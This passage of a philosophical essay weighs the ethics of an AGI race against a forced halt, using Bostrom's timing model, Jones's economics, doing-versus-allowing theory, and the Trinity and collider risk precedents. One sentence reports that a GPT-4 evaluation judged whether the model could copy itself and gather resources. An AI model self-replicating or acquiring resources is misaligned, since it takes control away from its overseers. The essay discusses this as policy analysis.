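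Samuel notes that governments have sometimes sought wide agreement on technologies that could threaten everyone, as in the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. She also cites an old Roman maxim that what touches all should be decided by all. The treaties show that countries can agree, but the agreement comes from governments, some of them unelected. Wong describes a stricter standard proposed for geoengineering, under which a decision is legitimate if it is made by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect people's moral rights. No such institution has been asked about AGI, and it isn't clear that one exists.

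In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres accuses the AI companies of tyranny because they are building, without the public's permission, something that they themselves call enormously dangerous. The article recalls that Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were an outsider he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Ten years later, Torres notes, OpenAI's board consists mainly of current and former executives, with a retired general and a computer scientist.

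Torres also predicts that the public would probably end the whole project if given a vote, but the polls don't support this. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred safety standards to a ban by three to one, and people who want standards presumably expect the companies to continue under them.

But the charge of tyranny doesn't depend on the prediction, because a ruler who does what the people would have chosen is still a tyrant if they had no say and can't remove him. By this definition, A is acting tyrannically whether or not its system is popular, and Altman's 2016 remark suggests that he could see why.

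C would be open to the same charge. If C forced both developers to stop, it would be making a decision for 8 billion people who hadn't chosen it to do so and couldn't vote it out, just as they can't vote out A. Torres, however, wants society, not an actor like C, to shut the companies down and put their heads on trial, and tells readers to boycott AI, protest and call their representatives.

The Sanders–Casar bill is harder to call tyrannical than C's halt. Not everyone would agree to it either, but Americans could vote out the legislators who passed it. People in other countries would have had no vote on it, which is a reason to prefer a treaty. Someone who objects to the race because nobody asked the public can therefore consistently campaign for the bill, but not for C's halt.

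## What stopping or delaying AGI would impose on people

Even if every voter supported a halt to AGI, people would go on dying of diseases that AGI might have cured. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs these deaths against the risk of extinction. He thinks it is misleading to compare building AGI to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers to compare it to a heart patient deciding whether to have bypass surgery. She may die on the operating table, but if she refuses, the disease will probably kill her within months.

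Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and says he has left future generations for later work. This is unexpected because his earlier estimates of how many people could one day live made even tiny extinction risks look unacceptable.

### Where 97% and 33% come from

Bostrom assumes that the average person now alive has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, it could produce treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

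Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. So launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the treatments added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to about 33%.

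Bostrom's calculation shows only what happens to life expectancy under its assumptions, as he explained to a reader who mistakenly thought he was calling a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most people who want a halt want AGI later, once it is safer.

### How long to wait

Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die during that year who would have lived to receive the treatments. Bostrom's equations give a fairly simple rule for balancing the two. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying now (1/40), *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes as soon as the risk has fallen to

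(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

If researchers cut the risk by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. Developers facing a 50% risk should wait a little over nine years to reach it, while developers facing a 5% risk should launch immediately. Waiting achieves nothing if research makes no progress, and very fast progress makes the wait short, so the longest waits come when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly.

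Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first is a discount rate, which makes a year of life count for less the further off it is. Discounting shrinks the value of the extra centuries, so it usually favours waiting longer. The second is quality of life. If life after AGI is twice as good as life now, people lose more by waiting, and the best delay gets shorter. The third is diminishing returns. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so Bostrom lets each extra year add less than the one before, which lengthens the wait again. With safety research cutting the risk by 10% a year, the best delays are:

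| Starting risk of extinction | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after AGI | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Even in the last row, developers who start with a 50% risk would launch when it was still about 21%.

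Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. At that rate, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, because most people alive now are young or middle-aged. The lower figure is the right one for delays of a few years, and using it in his rule cuts the 18.6% threshold to about 6%. Anyone who accepts the rest of his model should therefore be considerably more cautious than his tables suggest.

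Bostrom also thinks that the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects safety research to progress fastest when researchers can first study a finished AGI, with diminishing returns after that. He therefore advises reaching AGI quickly and then taking time before deploying it widely. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk now stands at 50%, the best plan is to wait about 16 months after AGI exists before wide deployment.

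### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Developers may move to countries with laxer rules, or militaries may continue development under a national-security exemption. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a system of control that outlasts its purpose, and a temporary pause could become permanent. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so developers might advance dangerously fast when it ended.

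*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that existing AI systems can still cause harm during a pause. Extending the pause by a month is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of later development by more than the risk those systems pose during that month.

Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. However, he estimates that current leads are only a few months. In the invented example, C is an outsider who would instead stop both developers by force for ten years. The example includes only the risk of war, so a real halt of that kind could do considerably more harm.

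### What the life-expectancy sums leave out

The easiest objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that people care about what happens after they die. In the comments, a reader calculated how much this matters. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, an eight-month delay is best for people now alive, giving them an average of 1,120 more years. If they gave up a tenth of those years for future generations, they would still have 1,008, and the launch could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

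Bostrom's model also treats a 20% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of one person in five. Each individual faces the same danger in both cases, but humanity survives in the second. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), one reason to distinguish them is that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, which doesn't help against extinction.

Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, so a view that counts only the living is closer to ordinary politics than its critics admit. He also says it may be only one part of a sound moral view. Both points seem fair, although governments that neglect the distant future may still care a great deal about whether their countries survive. Shulman and Thornley help settle the dispute in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue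 that democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of all future people, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by the living. But they also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even when it leaves out future generations.

A second problem is that an average can rise while most people lose. Suppose only one person in ten could get the treatments. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise the average as long as the risk of extinction was below 77%. Nine people in ten would face up to a 77% chance of death and gain nothing. If the treatments went only to the world's 3,000 or so billionaires, a successful launch would raise average life expectancy by about four and a half hours.

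Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, he says the best launch date is even earlier. This reasoning holds for the old patient in the running example, provided she can get the treatment. For a poor farmer who can't, giving extra weight to the worst off counts against launching, because she is already badly off and would bear the risk for other people's benefit.

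Someone who would get the treatment might also not want the gamble. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that people misjudge what they really want, but Häggström regards this as paternalism and a poor excuse for exposing them to a 95% risk of death. Bostrom's assumption of diminishing returns partly addresses Häggström's objection, but the best delay under that assumption is still zero when the starting risk is 5%.

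Other readers pointed out that people could live longer without AGI. Bostrom agrees that this would change his results. He says that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it would be far safer. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. His main tables assume that death rates stay the same until AGI arrives, which favours launching early.

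Häggström's most serious objection is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström asks for democratic approval from at least a solid majority of the world's population. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit similarly complained that Bostrom's patient seems to have no say in whether the operation goes ahead. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the odds can help her make it.

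That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy still fails, because a surgeon who proved that an operation would lengthen the average life on a ward would still have no right to operate on a patient who refused. The analogy is also a problem for C, which would be like closing the operating theatre to patients who had consented.

### Andreessen's claim and Jones's models

In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen called deaths from slower AI a form of murder, but he did not count the people AI might kill. He also wrote that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Fortune (2023) responded by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. The first question is a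 good one if specialised AI can find the new medicines, but if only AGI can, a halt does delay them. The second is harder for him to answer. He claimed that *any* slowing of AI costs lives, but even on Bostrom's figures, which are generous to AI, a world facing a 50% risk gains life expectancy by waiting nine years.

Andreessen also expects AI to make people much richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, examines how much risk those gains could justify. In the paper's first model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what the average person spends in a year. In the model, using AI is worthwhile as long as this ratio is lower than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. As people get richer, an extra dollar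 does less for them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises until it reaches 10 and they should stop using AI.

How soon people should stop developing AGI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of one in three. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start at all.

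In Jones's second model, which has a one-off risk like A's, the case for accepting a large risk depends far more on medical gains than on wealth. On the two more cautious assumptions he tests, 10% growth justifies a risk of at most 4.9% or 1.9%. Even infinite wealth raises these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because there is only so much that money can do for a person. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limits with 10% growth rise to 29% and 26.5%, because longer lives and a lower risk of extinction are the same kind of good, so gains in one can make up for losses in the other.

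Jones also finds that caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. It falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. This assumes, however, that the alternative is never having AI. If a halt postpones life-extending treatments by ten years, later generations still get them, so the halt protects their existence and deprives them of almost nothing. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma'* and, after correcting an error in his code, found that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

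In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) turned from the question of stopping AI to how much to spend on making it safer. By his estimate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the danger, even if future generations are given no weight. So there are ways to buy safety without depriving anyone of medicine, and C would have to explain why these were not enough.

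### The sum for C's halt

C's halt saves an expected 80 million lives from AI but loses an expected 1 million in the war it might start. Delaying the medicines loses an expected 19.6 million lives, which is 98% of the 20 million in the first version of the calculation, because there is a 2% chance that A's system would have killed everybody and cured nobody. The halt therefore loses 20.6 million expected lives, for a net saving of 59.4 million.

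If A's risk is *p* instead of 2%, halving it saves 4 billion × *p* lives, and the halt kills 1 million + 20 million × (1 − *p*) people. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.52%. Below that, C's halt kills more people than it saves. At a 2% risk, it also kills more than it saves if safety researchers achieve nothing during the ten years. For the halt to save as many people as it kills, they would need to lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which takes an improvement of only 1.4% a year.

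However, the result is very sensitive to how good the medicines are. In the example they prevent 2 million deaths a year, about 3% of the total, whereas Bostrom imagines treatments that would prevent nearly all of them. Keeping the rest of the example fixed gives:

| Deaths the medicines prevent each year | Expected lives lost to the delay, if A's risk is 2% | A's risk above which the halt saves lives |
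|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 19.6 million | 0.52% |
| 8 million | 78 million | 2% |
| 62 million (all deaths) | 608 million | 13% |

A person who expects AI to end nearly all disease and ageing should oppose C's halt if the risk of extinction is 2%, but not if it is 25%. Amodei gives 25% as the chance of things going really badly, which is the same risk if he means extinction. People who disagree about a halt may share the same ethics and differ only over what AI will do.

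By this sum, with the original medicines, C's halt would still save lives on balance even if the chance of war were as high as 60%. That is disturbing, because few people would let one actor run a 60% risk of killing 100 million people based on an estimate that nobody can check. This is a good reason not to judge the halt by the sum alone.

### Whether withholding a benefit imposes anything

In these sums, a patient's death for lack of a treatment is a cost of the halt. The third premise of the parity argument is the stronger claim that the halt *imposes* a cost on her. Whether that is right depends on the baseline, the state of affairs with which we compare an action's effects to decide whether it harms or benefits someone.

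One possible baseline is the present. The old patient has no treatment today, so C's halt takes nothing from her and only adds a risk of war. On this baseline C imposes 1 million expected deaths and A imposes 160 million, so there is little parity between them. But people can lose things they don't have yet. A thief who intercepts a worker's wages in the post robs him, even though the worker is no poorer than he was the day before.

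Another baseline is what would otherwise have happened. The patient would probably have got her treatment, so C's halt deprives her of it and perhaps of her life. Bostrom and Jones both use this baseline, which is the natural one for choosing between policies. Awkwardly, it also means that A has a valid excuse if B would build the same system anyway, so A would not be responsible for 160 million deaths even though C would be responsible for 20.6 million.

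Parfit's principle about groups avoids this result by comparing the race with a world in which A and B both stop. A and B are then responsible for the 2% risk, and C is still responsible for the delay. But C's responsibility depends on what other people were about to do. If parliament would have banned AGI a week later, C's halt would have made almost no difference to the patient.

The remaining baseline is what people are owed. On this view, an action imposes a loss only if it leaves someone with less than she has a claim to. The worker has a claim to his wages. The patient may well have a claim that nobody stop willing researchers from finding her a cure, but it probably doesn't extend to a cure that they can find only by wrongfully endangering everyone else. If the police stop a gang from stealing a kidney, the patient who would have received it may die, but the police have taken nothing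 that was hers. (Whether it is worse to prevent a rescue than to decline to attempt one is a further question.)

On this baseline, what C owes the patient depends on whether A wrongs the people it endangers. If it does, C can delay the medicines without taking anything the patient was entitled to. If A's risk is permissible, C has deprived her of a cure that A was free to make. To use this argument, a defender of the halt first has to show on other grounds that A's risk is wrong, because otherwise the defence of C assumes what A denies.

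The people who would die in C's war are in a different position from the patient. C imposes on them whichever baseline is right, because they are alive now, would otherwise have stayed alive, and are entitled to their lives. A treaty that halted AGI with no risk of war would not impose on anyone in this way. Its critics would have to base their case on the delayed medicines, which requires a baseline that counts the delay as an imposition.

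## Whether action and inaction, or ordinary and extraordinary risks, differ morally

Most of the people whom A endangers, like the farmer with the chickens, will neither build AGI nor try to stop others from building it. If A's system kills everyone, it would be odd to say that the farmer imposed that risk on the world by getting on with her work. But the parity argument treats letting the race go on as an unconsented imposition, on a par with racing and with forcing a halt. Whether that is right depends on a long dispute over whether killing people differs morally from letting them die.

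### Doing harm and allowing it

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared a judge with the driver of a runaway trolley. The judge can prevent a riot that will kill five people only by framing and executing an innocent man. The driver can steer away from five people only by running over one. Foot thought that the judge must not kill the man but that the driver may turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she explained that the judge must choose between killing one person and letting five die, whereas the driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers.

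Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. A person does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. A person allows harm by failing to interrupt the sequence, or by removing something that would have interrupted it. Doing harm violates a right against interference, while allowing it violates at most a right to be helped, and Foot held that rights against interference are usually stronger.

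Warren Quinn tried to explain why killing should be harder to justify than letting die. If it were not, other people could justifiably use a man's body whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose. His own wishes would never settle the matter, so in effect his body would belong to the community. Quinn's claim is about what it takes to justify an act, and unjustified killing and unjustified letting die can be equally wicked. This lets him answer James Rachels, who imagined one man drowning his young cousin in the bath and another who arrives with the same plan, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Quinn can agree with most people that the two men are equally bad.

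In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan argued that nobody can draw a line between doing and allowing harm that both fits ordinary judgments and matters morally. If people merely allow the harms that would have happened had they never existed, then a king who refuses to feed his starving younger brother counts as killing him, because without the king the brother would have inherited the throne and would not have starved. If people merely allow the harms that would have happened had they behaved differently, then a man who watches a woman drown when he could have saved her counts as killing her, and nobody ever merely allows harm.

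In her defence of the distinction, Fiona Woollard returns to Foot's sequences and asks whether a person's behaviour is part of the chain of events that reaches the victim or only a background condition for it. Pushing a boulder onto a man is part of the chain, but failing to stop a boulder that is already rolling normally isn't. She connects this to imposition, by which she means one person's needs or conduct intruding on what belongs to someone else. Doing harm intrudes on the victim, but a strict duty to prevent all harm would intrude on everyone else by putting their bodies and property at the service of whoever needed them. People therefore need both protection from harm and some freedom to let harm happen. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, objects that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm. But the farmer isn't a borderline case,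 and on Woollard's account she imposes nothing by staying out of the race.

### The developer, the bystander and actor C

If A's system kills people, A's own work began the sequence that killed them, so A does harm rather than merely allowing it, even though B would have built the same system. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and Howard-Snyder thinks his act is no less wrong than if Hans had not been there to replace him.

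C is harder to classify because it is also a bystander until it acts. If it does nothing, it allows a great many expected deaths but does no harm. If it forces a halt and a war breaks out, C has started a new and deadly sequence of events, even if other people fire the missiles.

The patients who die while waiting for medicines are the hardest to classify, because C would be stopping other people from saving them. Jeff McMahan describes a person who jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has placed there. If an enemy takes the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves the net to catch five other people, he only lets the jumper die. On McMahan's account, withdrawing aid can count as letting someone die only if the person who withdraws the aid also provided it. A could therefore abandon its own research and merely let the patients die, whereas C, which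 provided none of the research, would seem to harm them by ending it. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved, and thinks this is worse than letting die if the person preventing the rescue doesn't own the resources, as C doesn't own A's laboratories. Samuel Rickless, by contrast, counts removing any barrier to harm as merely allowing the harm.

The case for the halt may depend on whether deaths C causes count for more than deaths it allows, and on which deaths it causes. C saves 80 million expected lives by halving the risk from AI, and loses 1 million to the war and 19.6 million patients to the delay. If C causes only the war deaths, each can count for up to 60 times as much before the halt stops being worthwhile. If C also causes the patients' deaths, the limit is just under four times. Foot's judge may not kill one person to save five,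 which suggests a weight of more than five, and C must not act if it causes the patients' deaths too. Many people think a bystander may flip a switch to turn a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but he redirects an existing danger, whereas C's war would be a new one.

The fourth step of the parity argument, that no option is free of unconsented imposition, is therefore true of the world as a whole but false of the farmer's own conduct. If nobody stops the race, A and B impose a risk and she doesn't. C could also stay out, so its defenders can't say that it would impose something on people whatever it did. A could stop building, too. The distinction counts against the developer and C, but not against the bystander. The weak conclusion survives, because 80 million expected deaths might still outweigh the objection that C's halt is unilateral, though that objection doesn't apply to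 standing by.

A government that could stop the race can't simply claim the farmer's position. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* disaster, treats doing nothing as one option among others when a choice is unavoidable. Quinn goes further and argues that inaction can sometimes be killing. In his example, you are on a train, hurrying to rescue some drowning people, when you see a man tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because it is taking you where you want to go. Quinn thinks you kill the man, because the train is acting on your behalf. If you let it run for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded if somebody else had stopped it, he thinks you only let the man die.

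The US government resembles the passenger who wants to arrive. It wants American companies to reach AGI before Chinese ones, and Trump's plan to stop individual states from regulating AI would keep them from slowing development. Kenya's government is closer to the farmer. Even a government with no interest in AGI may have a duty to step in that a private person lacks, just as a parent who lets a child starve does something much worse than a stranger who doesn't send food.

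Past conduct can also create special duties. In a case Nathan Hanna discusses, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who drinks from it every afternoon. She must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. But if an unconscious person is lying across the only road, she may not drive over him to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. An AI company that helped start the race is in her position. It has a stronger duty than others to end the danger, but its guilt gives it no extra permission to kill bystanders while doing so. That counts against the strong conclusion in the case Yudkowsky had in mind, where the actor that stops everybody else is itself a developer.

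### Aims and side effects

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is harder to justify a harm you intend, as an end or as a means, than an equal harm you merely foresee. The usual example compares a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will die, with one who kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender. Defenders of the doctrine think the first may be permissible in a just war and the second is not.

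A doesn't aim at catastrophe, which would end its profits. C's aims depend on its methods. If C cuts the power to a data centre to stop the machines, any resulting deaths are a side effect. If it threatens to bomb a city unless the government there shuts A down, it is using the fear of people who have never worked for A, and the risk of war is part of its plan rather than a side effect.

But intending to coerce someone is not the same as intending to harm them. The passenger who grabs the wheel intends to override the taxi driver, but that hardly makes her worse than a driver who merely foresees the crash. Smith also doubts that intentions do much to distinguish tolerable risks from intolerable ones. He imagines a man who doesn't want any toast and switches on his toaster solely to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of a fire. If the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, most people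 would side with the man despite his nasty motive. So A's good intentions do little to make stopping it wrong, and a halt isn't wrong merely because it is coercive. The doctrine is a stronger objection to a halt that deliberately threatens people who had no part in the race.

### Which disasters would be normal

Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is extremely unlikely, but it is still a normal outcome in Smith's sense because it needs no special explanation. Smith tentatively links normalcy to responsibility. If a man making toast burns down his neighbour's house because of faulty wiring, part of the responsibility goes to the wiring, but a man who kills someone at Russian roulette bears all of it.

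Smith's test treats some forced halts differently from others. If C bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country and a war followed, the war would need no special explanation. It would be a normal outcome even if its probability were far below 1%, and C would be playing roulette with the people who died in it. If a parliament banned AGI and a war followed, historians would look for some further cause, such as a coup or a misread radar screen, so the risk from the ban is much more like the risk from making toast.

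C also can't excuse its war on the grounds that the average person's chance of dying in it is only one in 8,000. On Smith's account, if it would be normal for somebody in a group to die, there must be a particular member whose death would be normal, so spreading a risk across many people doesn't make it acceptable. The parity between A and C therefore holds for bombing but not for legislation.

### What makes a risk extraordinary

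People who think the risk from AGI is in a class of its own usually point out that it could end humanity, that the harm would be irreversible and impossible to compensate, and that nobody can avoid the risk. Ordinary risks share most of these features. Plane crashes also cause deaths that can't be undone or compensated, and an Amish farmer under a flight path can't avoid the risk of one.

Extinction differs from ordinary risks. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger one ends human history. A reader who counts only people alive today will find this less persuasive. But extinction also leaves no one to learn from the disaster, which is how societies make most dangers tolerable,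 as when engineers built safer bridges after earlier ones collapsed.

The invented forced halt has some of these features:

| | A's system, if it is deadly | C's forced halt, if it leads to war |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies | One person in 80 dies |
| Irreversibility | Complete | The deaths are permanent, but people can lift the ban |
| Compensation | Nobody is left to pay or be paid | Survivors can compensate the bereaved |
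| Escape | None | Some regions might escape the war, but not the ban |

These answers depend on the invented figures. A real war between nuclear powers could kill far more than 100 million people. A permanent halt that denied humanity a technology that would have ended most disease might even count as an existential risk, since the definition includes a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. So the claim that only the racers risk everything is most defensible when the alternative is a peaceful halt that somebody has the power to end.

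### The Trinity test

Physicists have twice had to decide whether to go ahead with an experiment that some people feared would destroy the world. Early in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat, until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Robert Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders. They decided to continue, because Germany might build a bomb first, while physicists worked out the danger. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and later said he had never believed in the danger.

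Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the report that Häggström quotes, which found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Häggström places it before the first test, but the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog dates it to August 1946, thirteen months afterwards. Wellerstein isn't sure that the physicists used exactly the same reasoning before the test. The report's closing request for further work therefore shows what they still didn't know a year after the test. A letter that Teller wrote in October 1945 is better evidence of their earlier doubts. He thought the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein points out that this argument also helped Teller make the hydrogen bomb sound safe.

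Popular accounts often put the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, a figure from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. As Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her, Compton gave about three in a million as the limit above which he would have abandoned the project, and said the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which looks like a slip. Bethe denied there had ever been any probability of ignition, which he called "simply impossible". Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

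The three-in-a-million limit is still useful for comparison, even if Compton never used it. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, that risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. A's 2% risk is more than 6,000 times higher. Buck also reports Compton saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to prefer C's war to A's race, since most people would survive the war.

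Oppenheimer and Compton made the choice, advised by a small circle of physicists. They didn't ask the public, and the written report stayed secret until 1973. A reader's comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog cites Daniel Ellsberg, who found no evidence that the scientists ever told the civilian authorities. Adolf Hitler heard about a similar danger from his armaments minister, Albert Speer, though Germany gave up on its bomb for other reasons. After the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In March 1946 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that physicists must examine such dangers in detail before testing. But before the 1946 tests in the Pacific, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider.

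### The collider

CERN, the European physics laboratory, was much more open in 2008, when it was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared that the machine's collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. CERN had a small group of physicists, most of them its own staff, review the danger and published their report, which a committee of outside scientists endorsed. Governments had some control over the decision, because CERN answered to a council of delegates from its twenty member states. But nobody asked voters in those states, or anyone in the rest of the world, and opponents had to go to court to be heard.

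The main safety argument was that cosmic rays have struck planets and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying them. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made further arguments about black holes. Any black hole the collider made should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left similar ones trapped inside the Earth. If both arguments failed, either it would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), though physicists published no figure.

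Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, admired the layers but argued that such small numbers can't be taken at face value. A safety report gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The chance that matters also includes the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that one such report in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if the report is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A flaw rate of one in a thousand isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they all received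 the scrutiny that leading ones do. Weapons physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had neglected one reaction, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Collider experts had already missed a gap in one of their own safety arguments. An American collider at Brookhaven ran for five years on an argument that relied on the Earth's survival so far. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that survivors will always find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original.

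Ord and colleagues then asked what would make the Large Hadron Collider acceptable. If people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and only one in 10,000 safety arguments of similar quality were seriously wrong, the chance of disaster given a mistake would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence and thought that CERN's report shouldn't settle the matter. They wanted a further review that included people from outside physics, and suggested that whenever a team assesses such risks, a rival team should try to show that the danger is real. As they expected, the collider started without any of this.

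Their argument matters most when the official figure is tiny. A's 2% could be too high as easily as too low. But suppose A produces a safety report that puts the risk at one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the report is flawed, and the risk is then still 2%, the real risk is about 0.2%, and the expected deaths rise from 8,000 to 16 million. Häggström notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with a report which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and added that more research was needed. The physicists' 1946 report was similar, but it relied on well-tested theory. A burning atmosphere would have meant that this theory was wrong, a failure that would need a special explanation. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent system would do.

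C's claim that its halt carries a 1% chance of war needs the same treatment. If there is a 10% chance that C has misjudged its opponents, and the real chance of war is then 30%, the overall chance is 3.9%, or 3.9 million expected deaths. The calculation would still favour the halt, but C would need other people to check its estimates, as CERN did. A legislature can publish its reasoning and let critics challenge it before it acts. A saboteur who did so would lose the advantage of surprise, so a secret halt would leave the decision to the few people who already favoured going ahead, as at Trinity.

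## Whether the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if its premises also support a conclusion that nobody accepts, and in that case at least one premise is false or too broad. The parity argument is open to this charge because its premises are general claims about risk and lack of consent, and people risk one another's lives every day without asking.

### Driving, flu and the steam engine

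In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that people whose ethics rests on duties and rights would find it hard to oppose AGI without hypocrisy. Building AGI only creates a risk that people will die, he says, and we also put strangers at risk of death when we drive to work or give someone the flu, so imposing such a risk can't be enough to make an act wrong. An opponent will reply that the risk from AGI is far larger, but Decker thinks that anyone who argues about numbers has "acceded to consequentialism", the view that only outcomes matter.

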